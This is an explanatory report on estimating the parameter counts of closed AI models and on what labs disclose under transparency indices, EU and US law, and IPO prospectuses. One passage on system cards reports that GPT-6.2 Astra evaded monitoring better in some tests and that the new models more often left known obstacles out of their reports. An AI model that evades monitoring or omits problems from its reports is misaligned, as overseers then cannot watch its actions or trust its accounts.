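The three intervals overlap between 3.2 trillion and 8.3 trillion, but each depends on its own scoring rule being right, so the overlap isn't a better estimate. The evidence suggests that GPT-5.5 probably has more than a trillion parameters, but is too imprecise to distinguish 2 trillion from 8 trillion.

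### Why cautious models look small

Frequent refusals lower a model's recall score and therefore its estimated size. Without extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.6's score implies about 1.26 trillion parameters, while Opus 4.8's implies 236 billion.

The low estimate for Opus 4.8 could mean that Anthropic made the model much smaller, but more frequent refusals are a likelier explanation. The same formula gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking about 440 billion parameters, nearly twice the estimate for Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic presents Opus as the larger line.

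The effect was even stronger between two Sonnet models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, which the formula converts to about 1.1 trillion parameters, while Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, which converts to about 49 billion. On fifth-tier questions, the older model declined 15% of the time and the newer one 85%. Li therefore treats estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds. He also notes that nobody can directly measure whether the newer model retains the answers to questions it declines.

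Post-training can change the estimate even when the model's size almost certainly stayed the same. The first version of Li's paper put Opus 4 at 1.4 trillion parameters and Opus 4.1 at 3.2 trillion, although Anthropic described Opus 4.1 as a post-training update of Opus 4. The two models also gave the same wrong answer to eight of the nine obscure questions that both missed, which suggests that they share a base model.

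Restoring the penalty for wrong answers would raise the estimates for cautious models, but the results would still depend heavily on the scoring rule. The estimate for Opus 4.7 rises from 538 billion with no penalty to 1.5 trillion with a two-point penalty, while the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost never declines to answer, falls from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion. GPT-4.1 therefore looks four times as large as Opus 4.7 without the penalty and slightly smaller with it.

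### Memorised popular texts

Asking a model to continue a famous book avoids some of these problems. No other model has to grade the answers, and a request for a single missing word gives the model less reason to refuse. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests how accurately models continue 37 well-known texts, including *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution.

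Almost every developer's training data should include many copies of these texts. If so, differences in accuracy should depend more on a model's size than on whether it saw the text. As a check, Nikolić ranked the texts by how well each model predicted them. The rankings agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.91 between pairs of models. For four obscure recent texts, the average correlation was only 0.43.

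He gave each model fragments of 4 to 24 words and asked for the next word, using five different prompts for each fragment and 123,000 prompts per model in total. He then calculated the model's accuracy for each text and fragment length. To try to separate memorisation from general skill at prediction, he also produced a second set of figures by subtracting the model's accuracy on the obscure texts.

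Nikolić then combined all 444 figures into one number, z, using weights that spread the models out as much as possible. For 19 dense open-weight models of 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, he fitted this formula:

parameters in billions ≈ 41.2 × e^(0.62 × z)

R² was 0.95. When he left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two. These results are better than Li's, but they cover a narrower and easier set of models.

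A second test compares two models by their average difference in accuracy on each text. If neither model were better, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. The test therefore repeatedly flips the signs of some of the differences and checks how often the total is as large as the real one. If this happens less than 5% of the time, the test classes the more accurate model as larger. Among the dense models, about 91% of these classifications were right.

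Neither test gives a precise size for a mixture-of-experts model. Nikolić assumes that such a model can't memorise more than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, so he reports a lower bound. This bound is the larger of half the formula's estimate and the size of the largest dense model that the target beats in the pairwise test.

He checked this on 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models, including these six:

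| Model | Actual total | Lower bound | Bound as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 405 billion | 40% |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 1 trillion | 111 billion | 11% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 143 billion | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 670 billion | 405 billion | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 111 billion | 28% |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 176 billion | 151 billion | 86% |

All 16 lower bounds were below the true size, but 16 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17%. The procedure also compares each target with all 19 dense models and sets the bound at the size of the largest one the target beats, so a single false win can set the bound too high.

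For closed models, the lower bounds are 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Claude Sonnet 4 and 111 billion for GPT-4o. The Sonnet 4 bound conflicts with the model's recall-based estimate of 49 billion, which has a 90% interval that reaches only about 157 billion. Sonnet 4's very high refusal rate suggests that the recall estimate is the wrong one.

Three methods have been used to estimate the size of GPT-4o. Erdil's estimate from price and speed is 100 billion to 400 billion parameters, and Nikolić's lower bound is 111 billion. The first version of Li's paper used recall to estimate 720 billion, with an interval from 241 billion to 2.1 trillion. A size of about 300 billion would fit all three, though Li later abandoned the scoring used for his estimate.

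The bounds are less informative about trends. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a bound of 111 billion, which Nikolić takes as a sign that OpenAI kept to a strict ceiling on size. But MiMo-V2-Pro and Llama 4 Maverick have the same bound even though one is two and a half times the size of the other, so OpenAI's models could differ in size at least as much.

The method would also underestimate a model's size if heavy training on code had erased literature from its memory, or if its developer had deliberately removed famous texts. The tester must be able to turn off extended reasoning, so the method doesn't work on models that always reason before answering.

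### Traces in the service's responses

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could also work out a model's width (the length of the lists of numbers that pass through its layers) from numerical information that some commercial services returned. Most commercial providers later restricted that information.

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for outsiders to estimate a model's width, number of layers and parameter count. The method combines the limited probability information that a service may still return with measurements of its response time. On 32 open-weight models, its width estimates were off by 23% on average, or 9% for mixture-of-experts models. For models above three billion parameters, when the width estimate was accurate, the average error in the number of layers and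 the parameter count was up to about 53%.

At that error, a model with 100 billion parameters would typically be estimated at around 47 billion or 153 billion. The parameter count of a standard dense model grows with the square of its width, so overestimating the width by 23% would overstate the count by about 51%, even with the right number of layers.

The method is also expensive. Ellis and colleagues found that models with billions of parameters required more than 200 billion tokens of queries. At GPT-4o's 2024 price of $10 per million output tokens, that would cost about $2 million, and a provider would probably notice that many queries.

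The total size of a mixture-of-experts model is probably especially hard to recover this way. Its width and number of layers don't determine how many experts it has, and its response time depends mostly on the computation done for each token. An accurate estimate of such a model's width therefore doesn't imply an equally accurate estimate of its total parameter count.

### Rival figures for Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus

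Elon Musk has put his company's Grok 4.20 at 0.5 trillion parameters and Anthropic's Claude Opus at 5 trillion. The table compares these figures with the outside estimates, all in trillions of parameters, with 90% intervals in brackets. The recall test is Li's, and the memorised-text bound is Nikolić's. The revised figures for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are calculated from their scores without extended thinking.

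| Model | Musk | Recall test, first version | Outside readers' correction | Recall test, revised | Memorised texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.5 | 0.54 (0.18–1.6) | 0.77 (0.14–4.4) | 0.69 (0.22–2.2) | – |
| Claude Opus | 5 | – | – | – | – |
| Opus 4 | – | 1.4 (0.48–4.2) | – | – | – |
| Opus 4.1 | – | 3.2 (1.1–9.5) | – | – | – |
| Opus 4.5 | – | 3.4 (1.1–10.0) | – | 0.89 (0.28–2.9) | – |
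| Opus 4.6 | – | 5.3 (1.8–15.6) | 1.4 (0.25–8.0) | 1.26 (0.39–4.0) | at least 0.43 |
| Opus 4.7 | – | 4.0 (1.4–12.0) | 1.1 (0.20–6.5) | 0.54 (0.17–1.7) | – |
| Opus 4.8 | – | – | – | 0.24 (0.07–0.76) | – |

Musk's figure for Grok 4.20 falls inside all three intervals, and the revised recall estimate of 689 billion parameters is only 38% higher. This is weak confirmation, though, because 0.3 trillion or 1.5 trillion would also fall inside all three.

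In Li's comparisons of successive Opus versions, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each gave few or none of the same wrong answers as the version before. This suggests that Anthropic retrained or substantially changed the model each time, so a size estimate that is right for one version may be wrong for the next.

If Musk meant Opus 4.6, his figure of 5 trillion parameters is about four times the revised recall estimate. It is somewhat above the top of the revised interval but inside the wider interval from the outside readers' correction. The gap is much larger for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, whose revised intervals end at 1.7 trillion and about 0.76 trillion. But refusals lower these estimates, so the estimates don't rule out a much larger model.

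The estimate closest to Musk's figure is the 5.3 trillion for Opus 4.6 in Li's first version. It gives Musk's claim little support, because Li has since replaced the scoring and some of the questions that produced it. The lower bound of 433 billion from memorised text is also compatible with 5 trillion, but it would then be only about 9% of the true size, looser than the bound for any of the 16 open-weight models, the loosest of which was 11%.

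Musk's figures also imply that Opus is ten times as large as Grok 4.20. A tenfold difference in size should add about 16 points on the revised recall test, but Opus 4.6 scored only 4 points higher. Each model's score typically differs from the fitted line by about 5 points, so the gap between two models typically differs from the predicted gap by about 7. A shortfall of nearly 12 points is therefore unusual but possible, and Grok 4.20's greater willingness to guess could explain part of it. Opus 4.6 may well be larger than its revised estimate, but 2 trillion parameters would fit all the outside evidence in the table better than 5 trillion does.

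## What is disclosed about model size, and to whom?

Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model. For most leading closed models, the public has only leaks, outside estimates and the occasional post by an executive. European regulators can demand the number from developers, and companies that build products on a model can ask for at least a rough figure. The main state laws on frontier AI in California and New York don't require developers to disclose it.

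### The GPT-4 report

According to The Decoder, GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first OpenAI model without a published parameter count. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a transformer trained on public and licensed data and then refined using human feedback. It gives no further details about the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" without elaborating on either. OpenAI planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

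The report still has a good deal about scale, but with the units removed. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss before training finished, by fitting a curve to much smaller models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is training compute, and c is the loss that more compute can't remove. These smaller models each used at most about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The chart of the results sets GPT-4's compute to 1, so it shows that the prediction worked but not how many operations the training took.

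Some outsiders tried to estimate GPT-4's size anyway. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used that chart, and the assumption that GPT-4 followed Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws, to estimate roughly 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that would have taken about 9,000 times GPT-3's training compute. The parameter estimate is more than nine times the figure that later leaked.

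Fortune (2023) reported that Jakub Pachocki, then a member of OpenAI's technical staff, attributed part of GPT-4's improvement to its larger size and to more training data. The public therefore knew that GPT-4 was bigger than its predecessor, but not how much bigger.

### The leaked figure

The usual figure for GPT-4 is about 1.8 trillion parameters. The most detailed account, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis in July 2023, describes 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process each token, plus about 55 billion parameters that every token uses. That makes about 1.83 trillion total parameters and 277 billion active ones. The same account gives 13 trillion training tokens, which would put training compute at about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

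These numbers are consistent with each other, but that is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because someone could have invented consistent numbers. In a March 2024 keynote speech, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also said that OpenAI's latest model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. Nvidia supplies OpenAI's chips, so he may have known the real figure, or he may have been repeating the widely repeated one. OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

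Other estimates depend on this one. Erdil scaled his GPT-4o estimate down from it, so an error in the leak would carry over.

### What developers publish now

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of the GPT series, credits the GPT-4 report with starting the practice of presenting benchmark results, safety disclosures and admitted limitations together. Current system cards, the documents developers publish alongside new models, follow that practice. They have become very long, but most of the added length describes how the model behaves.

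OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has about one page on the model's data and training and about 28 on whether people can monitor its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) again has one chapter on data and training and many on biological, cyber and self-improvement risks. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes some of that card's less flattering findings, including that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests, and that both new models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports on their work.

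Anthropic's disclosures are similar. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also raises Anthropic's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi found no meaningful change in the section on training for the next version.

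Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the two names share one parameter count. It gives a price of $40 per million output tokens and a generation speed up to 30% faster than version 5.1's. It also describes an optional fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price. Because the same model is now offered at two speeds and two prices, its size is harder to estimate from them.

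Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have published a parameter count for any of these models. Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 describes a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer, which means the total and active parameter counts differ, but it gives neither. Meta released the weights of its Llama 4 models, so outsiders can verify Maverick's count of 402 billion parameters.

Open weights reveal a model's parameter count but leave most other questions about its training unanswered. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

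### Musk's figures

Elon Musk has discussed parameter counts much more openly than other heads of AI companies. In posts on 8 and 9 April 2026, he listed xAI models in training with up to 10 trillion parameters and said Grok 4.20 had 0.5 trillion. He also implied that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had 1 trillion and Claude Opus 5 trillion. According to NDTV Profit (2026), he wrote on 28 June that Grok 4.5 was based on V9, a 1.5-trillion-parameter model.

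| Model | Musk's figure | Standing of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.5 trillion | First-hand |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | First-hand |
| Largest xAI model in training, April 2026 | 10 trillion | First-hand, about an unfinished model |
| Claude Sonnet | 1 trillion | Claim about a rival |
| Claude Opus | 5 trillion | Claim about a rival |

His figures for xAI's own models deserve more weight, because he is in a position to know them and has repeated them consistently. NDTV Profit also gives 0.5 trillion for the model then serving Grok's users, which it calls "v8-small". The 10-trillion figure is much less informative about capability, because a developer can abandon a model during training or use it only to train smaller ones.

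Musk doesn't run Anthropic, and he gave no evidence for his Claude figures. They also suit him commercially, because they make Grok look efficient. In the June post, he said early tests put Grok 4.5 close to Opus or perhaps ahead of it. If Opus really has 5 trillion parameters, Grok 4.5 would have achieved this at less than a third of the size. Outside estimates fit his Grok 4.20 figure reasonably well and his Opus figure poorly. Anthropic doesn't seem to have confirmed or denied either Claude figure, but its silence isn't evidence either way, since it doesn't normally discuss model sizes.

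Even the first-hand figures are undocumented. Musk gave one number per model, without active parameter counts or layer sizes that would let readers check it for consistency, and a social media post is a less formal commitment than a securities filing.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced the most systematic record of what developers disclose, a scorecard run mainly by university researchers. It covers foundation models, which are large models that can serve many purposes. It scores each company on its flagship model, using 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each.

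*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 indicators, of which 34 cover the resources used to build the model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use after release. The team asked companies to report on each indicator, and gathered public information for six important companies that didn't. Two researchers scored every answer independently, agreeing on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settling the rest by discussion. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average. A low score can therefore partly reflect a company's lack of interest in taking part.

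| Edition | Companies scored | Companies that submitted reports | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Not requested | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 14 of 19 contacted | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 of 23 contacted | 41 | 95 |

The 2025 edition was still the current one in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) covered it. The article rightly warned readers to be careful with the 17-point fall. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same from 2024. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and changed the other 36, often making them stricter. A new procedure had also raised the 2024 average. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), 14 developers supplied reports, which they used to publish information that had not been public before.

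Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but did not disclose it in 2025, even though it was one of the highest scorers. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

Model size has little effect on the total score. It is one of five items in a single indicator on basic model properties, along with input types, output types, components and architecture. A company must disclose all five to get the point. In principle, a company could score 99 out of 100 without revealing its model's size, and a company that publishes an exact parameter count gets no point if it leaves out any of the other four items. Earlier editions spread these properties over more indicators, so the scores aren't a good record of how disclosure of size has changed.

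The website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI as scoring zero on all four indicators about the model itself, including the one on basic properties. Anthropic isn't on that list, but it may not have disclosed a model size either, since a point on any of the four indicators would keep it off.

Mistral's zero was for Medium 3, a closed model, but a year later the company published the weights of Large 4. A developer can therefore be among the least or most open about size, depending on which model the researchers pick.

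Companies that release their models' weights aren't necessarily transparent about anything else. DeepSeek scored 32 for transparency and Alibaba 26, although anyone can count the parameters of the models they were scored on. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) concludes that transparency currently depends mostly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on an industry-wide incentive.

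### What the law requires

Wan and colleagues write that the first edition of the Index contributed to the transparency requirements of the EU AI Act. The Act requires developers to record model size. The table compares its provisions with the EU's voluntary code and two American state laws.

| Provision | Must the developer record size? | Who can see it? | What triggers it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | Yes | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Supplying a general-purpose model in the EU |
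| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | Yes | Companies that build the model into their own systems | The same |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 and Annex XIII | Size is one criterion for classifying a model | The European Commission | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, or a decision by the Commission |
| EU Code of Practice, documentation form | Yes, the total count | Authorities see the number, and companies building on the model see a range | Signing the code's transparency chapter |
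| California, SB 53 | No | – | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | – | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations |

Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires developers to document "the architecture and number of parameters" of their models. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027. The public doesn't see this documentation. Article 53 requires a public summary of the training content, but authorities must keep the technical documentation confidential where it contains trade secrets. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The exemption makes sense for size at least, because anyone can count an open model's parameters.

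Annex XII gives companies that build on a model the same item, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025. On its form, providers give the authorities the total number of parameters to at least two significant figures, but give companies building on the model only a range. The highest range is anything above 1 trillion, so the form is least informative to these companies about the largest models. Mistral Large 4, with 1.05 trillion parameters, would fall in the same range as Astra, if the rumour that Astra has 10 trillion is right.

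OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which doesn't include the form. Both must still comply with the Act, but they have to show that they do in some other way.

Size also helps determine which models the Act covers. Recital 98, part of its explanatory introduction, suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general enough to be covered. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 instead use training compute, with an indicative threshold of 10²³ FLOP. A billion-parameter model would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, so many models that are large enough under the recital would fall below it.

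Compute is again the main trigger for classifying a model as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as safety testing and incident reporting. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, using criteria in Annex XIII. The annex lists the number of parameters first, but also includes training data, compute, test results and number of users. A dense model with 405 billion parameters would pass the threshold after about 4 trillion training tokens, while Large 4 would need about 32 trillion because it has far fewer active parameters. Large 4 has more parameters in total, so a trigger based on total parameters would have treated it as the greater risk.

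California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a report for each new frontier model, covering matters such as its release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require developers to disclose the parameter count or the exact training compute, and they can redact trade secrets. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's approach closely, and the act takes effect in January 2027.

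The California threshold might still indicate model size indirectly. If a developer files a report because a model passed 10²⁶ operations, outsiders know the minimum compute used to train it. If all of that compute went into training on 50 trillion tokens, the model would have at least about 330 billion active parameters. But this estimate would be weak, because the law also counts later training such as reinforcement learning, and a cautious developer might also report a model below the threshold.

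### Should developers publish the number?

Developers have some competitive reason to keep model size secret. A rival who knew a model's size could run Erdil's price calculation backwards to estimate the developer's profit margin. The rival might also learn from the count that a much larger or sparser design had worked, and so avoid some expensive experiments.

Secrecy may work better against the public than against rivals, who share suppliers and hire each other's staff. Musk, for example, has claimed to know the size of Claude models, though his figures may be wrong. Some companies also disclose a lot and stay in business. One company told the Index team that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for firms that sell to other businesses, but the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell to businesses, so having business customers can't be the obstacle by itself. However,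 none of the three is competing to build the most capable model, so they probably have less to lose from disclosure than OpenAI does.

OpenAI's safety argument is harder to assess because the company never spelled it out. The most plausible version is that less careful developers could learn from a published count how large a model they need to build. GPT-3 offers some support for this, since other developers had announced several larger models by the end of 2021. But as Hoffmann and colleagues later showed, GPT-3 was far too large for the amount of text it was trained on, so anyone who copied its size repeated that mistake. A parameter count is little help in building a model without the training data and methods, and the safety case for withholding those methods, or the weights, is much stronger than the case for withholding the count.

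Wan and colleagues argue that transparency about AI companies is necessary for corporate governance, for reducing harm and for competition. One objection to applying this argument to model size is that a parameter count is a poor guide to harm. A regulator worried about cyberattacks learns far more from OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity than it would from the model's parameter count.

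But that statement rests largely on tests that OpenAI chose and interpreted. Wan and colleagues found that companies often give too little detail for outsiders to repeat their evaluations, and that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the test questions. A parameter count doesn't depend on how anyone designs a test, and an inspector with access to the model could check it quickly. Disclosing it would also help customers notice if a developer replaced a model with a smaller one under the same name. However, a regulator could get most of these benefits from confidential disclosure of the kind the EU requires.

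The research argument does require parameter counts to be published. If OpenAI published the count for GPT-5.5, it would replace Li's very wide interval, and researchers could check whether his method works on closed models at all. They can learn a lot about the effects of size in general from open-weight models, which Mozilla puts only about four months behind closed ones. But they can't use those models to determine how much of GPT-5.5's improvement over GPT-5.4 came from size.

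Publishing parameter counts after a delay would answer much of the objection that disclosure helps competitors. Any advantage OpenAI gained by hiding GPT-4's size in March 2023 has surely gone, since many smaller models now outperform GPT-4 and rivals have had the leaked figure for over three years. Confirming or correcting that figure would do OpenAI very little harm, and it would give a firmer basis to other estimates, including Erdil's for GPT-4o.

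## How does a lab's ownership affect what outsiders know?

A lab's ownership largely determines which financial facts it makes public, but has little effect on whether outsiders learn the size of its models. A listed company must publish its revenue, debts and main risks, while a private one can withhold most of this. Yet DeepSeek, a private company with almost no public accounts, releases models whose parameters anyone can count, and Alphabet, Google's listed parent company, doesn't disclose the size of Gemini.

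| Lab | Ownership | Financial information open to the public | Size of its leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026, controlled by its founders | Its own prospectus and regular reports | Not known to be published |
| OpenAI | Private company under a nonprofit foundation | The foundation's tax returns, and whatever the company or its investors release | Not known to be published |
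| Google DeepMind | Unit of Alphabet, a listed group | Group accounts | Not known to be published |
| Meta's AI lab | Unit of Meta, a listed group | Group accounts | Countable for open-weight models |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed and controlled by Elon Musk | Accounts for a division that also includes the social network X | Stated in Musk's posts |
| DeepSeek | Private | Almost none | Countable |
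| Zhipu (Z.ai) and MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong | Their own prospectuses and regular reports | Countable for open-weight models |

### Materiality

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. Its main part is the prospectus, which investors read before they buy. SEC rules prescribe much of the content, such as audited accounts, the main risks and the cash the company has already committed to spend. The company must also add any other material information needed to keep the rest from misleading readers.

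The US Supreme Court held in TSC Industries v. Northway (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, given everything else that is public. For events that may never happen, the Court said in Basic v. Levinson (1988) that materiality depends on both how likely the event is and how much it would matter. A 10% chance of losing a customer who brings in half of all revenue can be material, while the certain loss of a tiny customer usually isn't.

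A company can sometimes keep even a material fact secret. In Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a company's silence breaches the SEC's main antifraud rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Liability for a prospectus is stricter, because buyers can also sue if it omits a material fact that the rules require.

No SEC rule specifically requires a parameter count, so a lab would have to disclose one only if it were material and leaving it out made the prospectus misleading. A lab can plausibly argue that it isn't material, because investors care about model size for its effect on costs and sales, and the accounts already give both. Investors could reply that size would help them judge future costs, since a lab that earns its revenue with a 5-trillion-parameter model may have more room to cut costs than one that earns the same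 with a 500-billion-parameter model. But the cost of producing a million tokens would show this more directly, and no rule specifically requires that figure either.

Share buyers would have a much better case that a false parameter count was material if the company had promoted it in a prospectus, for example by claiming 10 trillion parameters for a model that had 1 trillion.

### Anthropic's prospectus

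Anthropic submitted a confidential draft to the SEC on 1 June 2026 and published its S-1 on 26 October. It filed an amendment on 2 November and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

These documents revealed a great deal about Anthropic's finances. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, the November amendment reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and spending of $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* counts 88 risk factors over 93 pages. It also cites Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. According to Mint, these customers probably include other AI labs that train their models on Claude's answers.

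The largest figure is the $895.4 billion total of Anthropic's contractual obligations, almost all for compute and infrastructure. That is about 27 times its revenue for the nine months. An analysis in the National Law Review found that Anthropic left the table for these obligations blank in its first confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the public filing of 26 October. Anthropic filled it in on 2 November. The total excludes contracts without fixed amounts, under which Anthropic estimated it might pay another $150 billion to $175 billion.

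Outsiders had been able to work out part of the total before then. AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) put the commitments in Anthropic's own announcements at more than $180 billion. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, from a Kenyan news site, added up the contracts named in the October filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gave a higher figure after a close reading of the same document. (Mowshowitz is the blogger known as thezvi.)

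| Date in 2026 | Known commitments | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September | over $180 billion | Anthropic's announcements |
| 26 October | about $637 billion | Kahawatungu's sum of named contracts |
| 28 October | roughly $800 billion | Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1 |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's completed table |
| After 10 November | $900.9 billion | Later prospectus, as reported by Mint |

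Some of the increase from $180 billion to the November total came from contracts that Anthropic signed after the end of September. But most of it probably reflects the duty to disclose, since a private company could have left many of these contracts unannounced.

Anthropic's prospectus doesn't seem to disclose the size of its models. Neither Mint's list of striking numbers nor Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways includes a parameter count, and both would probably have mentioned one, given how long people have guessed at Claude's size. This isn't proof, because the prospectus runs to more than 400 pages.

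Outsiders can't work out a model's parameter count from the accounts either. Suppose a tenth of the $18.8 billion was spent on one training run, at $3 per chip per hour. That buys about 630 million chip-hours. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and the run achieves 40% of that, the total is about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With 50 trillion training tokens, the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 3 trillion active parameters. If the run instead used 2% of the $18.8 billion and 100 trillion tokens, the estimate falls to 300 billion active parameters. Both sets of assumptions are plausible, and neither gives the total parameter count, which can be many times the active count.

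Spending on safety research is similar. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which covers a draft that Reuters had seen, notes that Anthropic didn't disclose how much it had spent on this research. But in a blog post that month, the company had volunteered that safety took 6% of its AI research compute in a sample week in July. So even after a lab is listed, some of the most informative technical figures about it may still be those it chooses to publish.

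### Who could make Anthropic publish the number?

Ordinary shareholders can't force Anthropic to publish the sizes of its models. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and is held by a company the seven co-founders own. According to Mint, four of the seven can decide any ordinary issue. Even if every other shareholder voted for a resolution to publish model sizes, they would have only 49.9% of the vote, and such resolutions are usually only advisory.

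The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. It elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), though Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Directors of a Delaware company can inspect its records for purposes connected with their role, so they could presumably learn a model's size, but they owe the company confidentiality.

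Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law requires such a company to report to its shareholders on this purpose at least every two years, but gives it a lot of freedom over what to measure. A board could decide that either openness or secrecy about model size serves the purpose, so the company's legal form doesn't determine whether it discloses that information.

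### SpaceX's prospectus

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and published its S-1 in May. The trade publication MLex noted that this was the first S-1 to set out the regulatory risks of a major generative AI platform, because Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't yet gone public.

Reports on SpaceX's filing mention parameters, unlike the known coverage of Anthropic's. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026), a TechCrunch report, quotes SpaceX's expectation that its next generation of AI will scale to "multiple trillions of parameters". SpaceX presented this as a step change in reasoning and overall intelligence.

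The phrase could cover anything from 2 trillion parameters to 10 trillion or more, so it is much vaguer than Musk's April post about a 10-trillion-parameter model in training. Lawyers have good reason to prefer the vague version, because an exact target would have been easier to miss and to sue over. US law gives listed companies some statutory protection when their forecasts turn out wrong, but that protection doesn't extend to initial public offerings.

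Neither auditors nor the SEC vouch for the target, though TechCrunch wrote that it is now in "the audited annals of SEC history". Auditors examine a company's financial statements, not its plans for future models. The cover of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC hasn't judged the document's accuracy.

SpaceX probably mentioned model size because it was asking investors to value it as an AI company. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* found that SpaceX attributed 93% of its claimed $28.5 trillion potential market to AI. In that context, a large parameter count suggests future growth to investors, so readers should treat it as marketing until there is a model to test.

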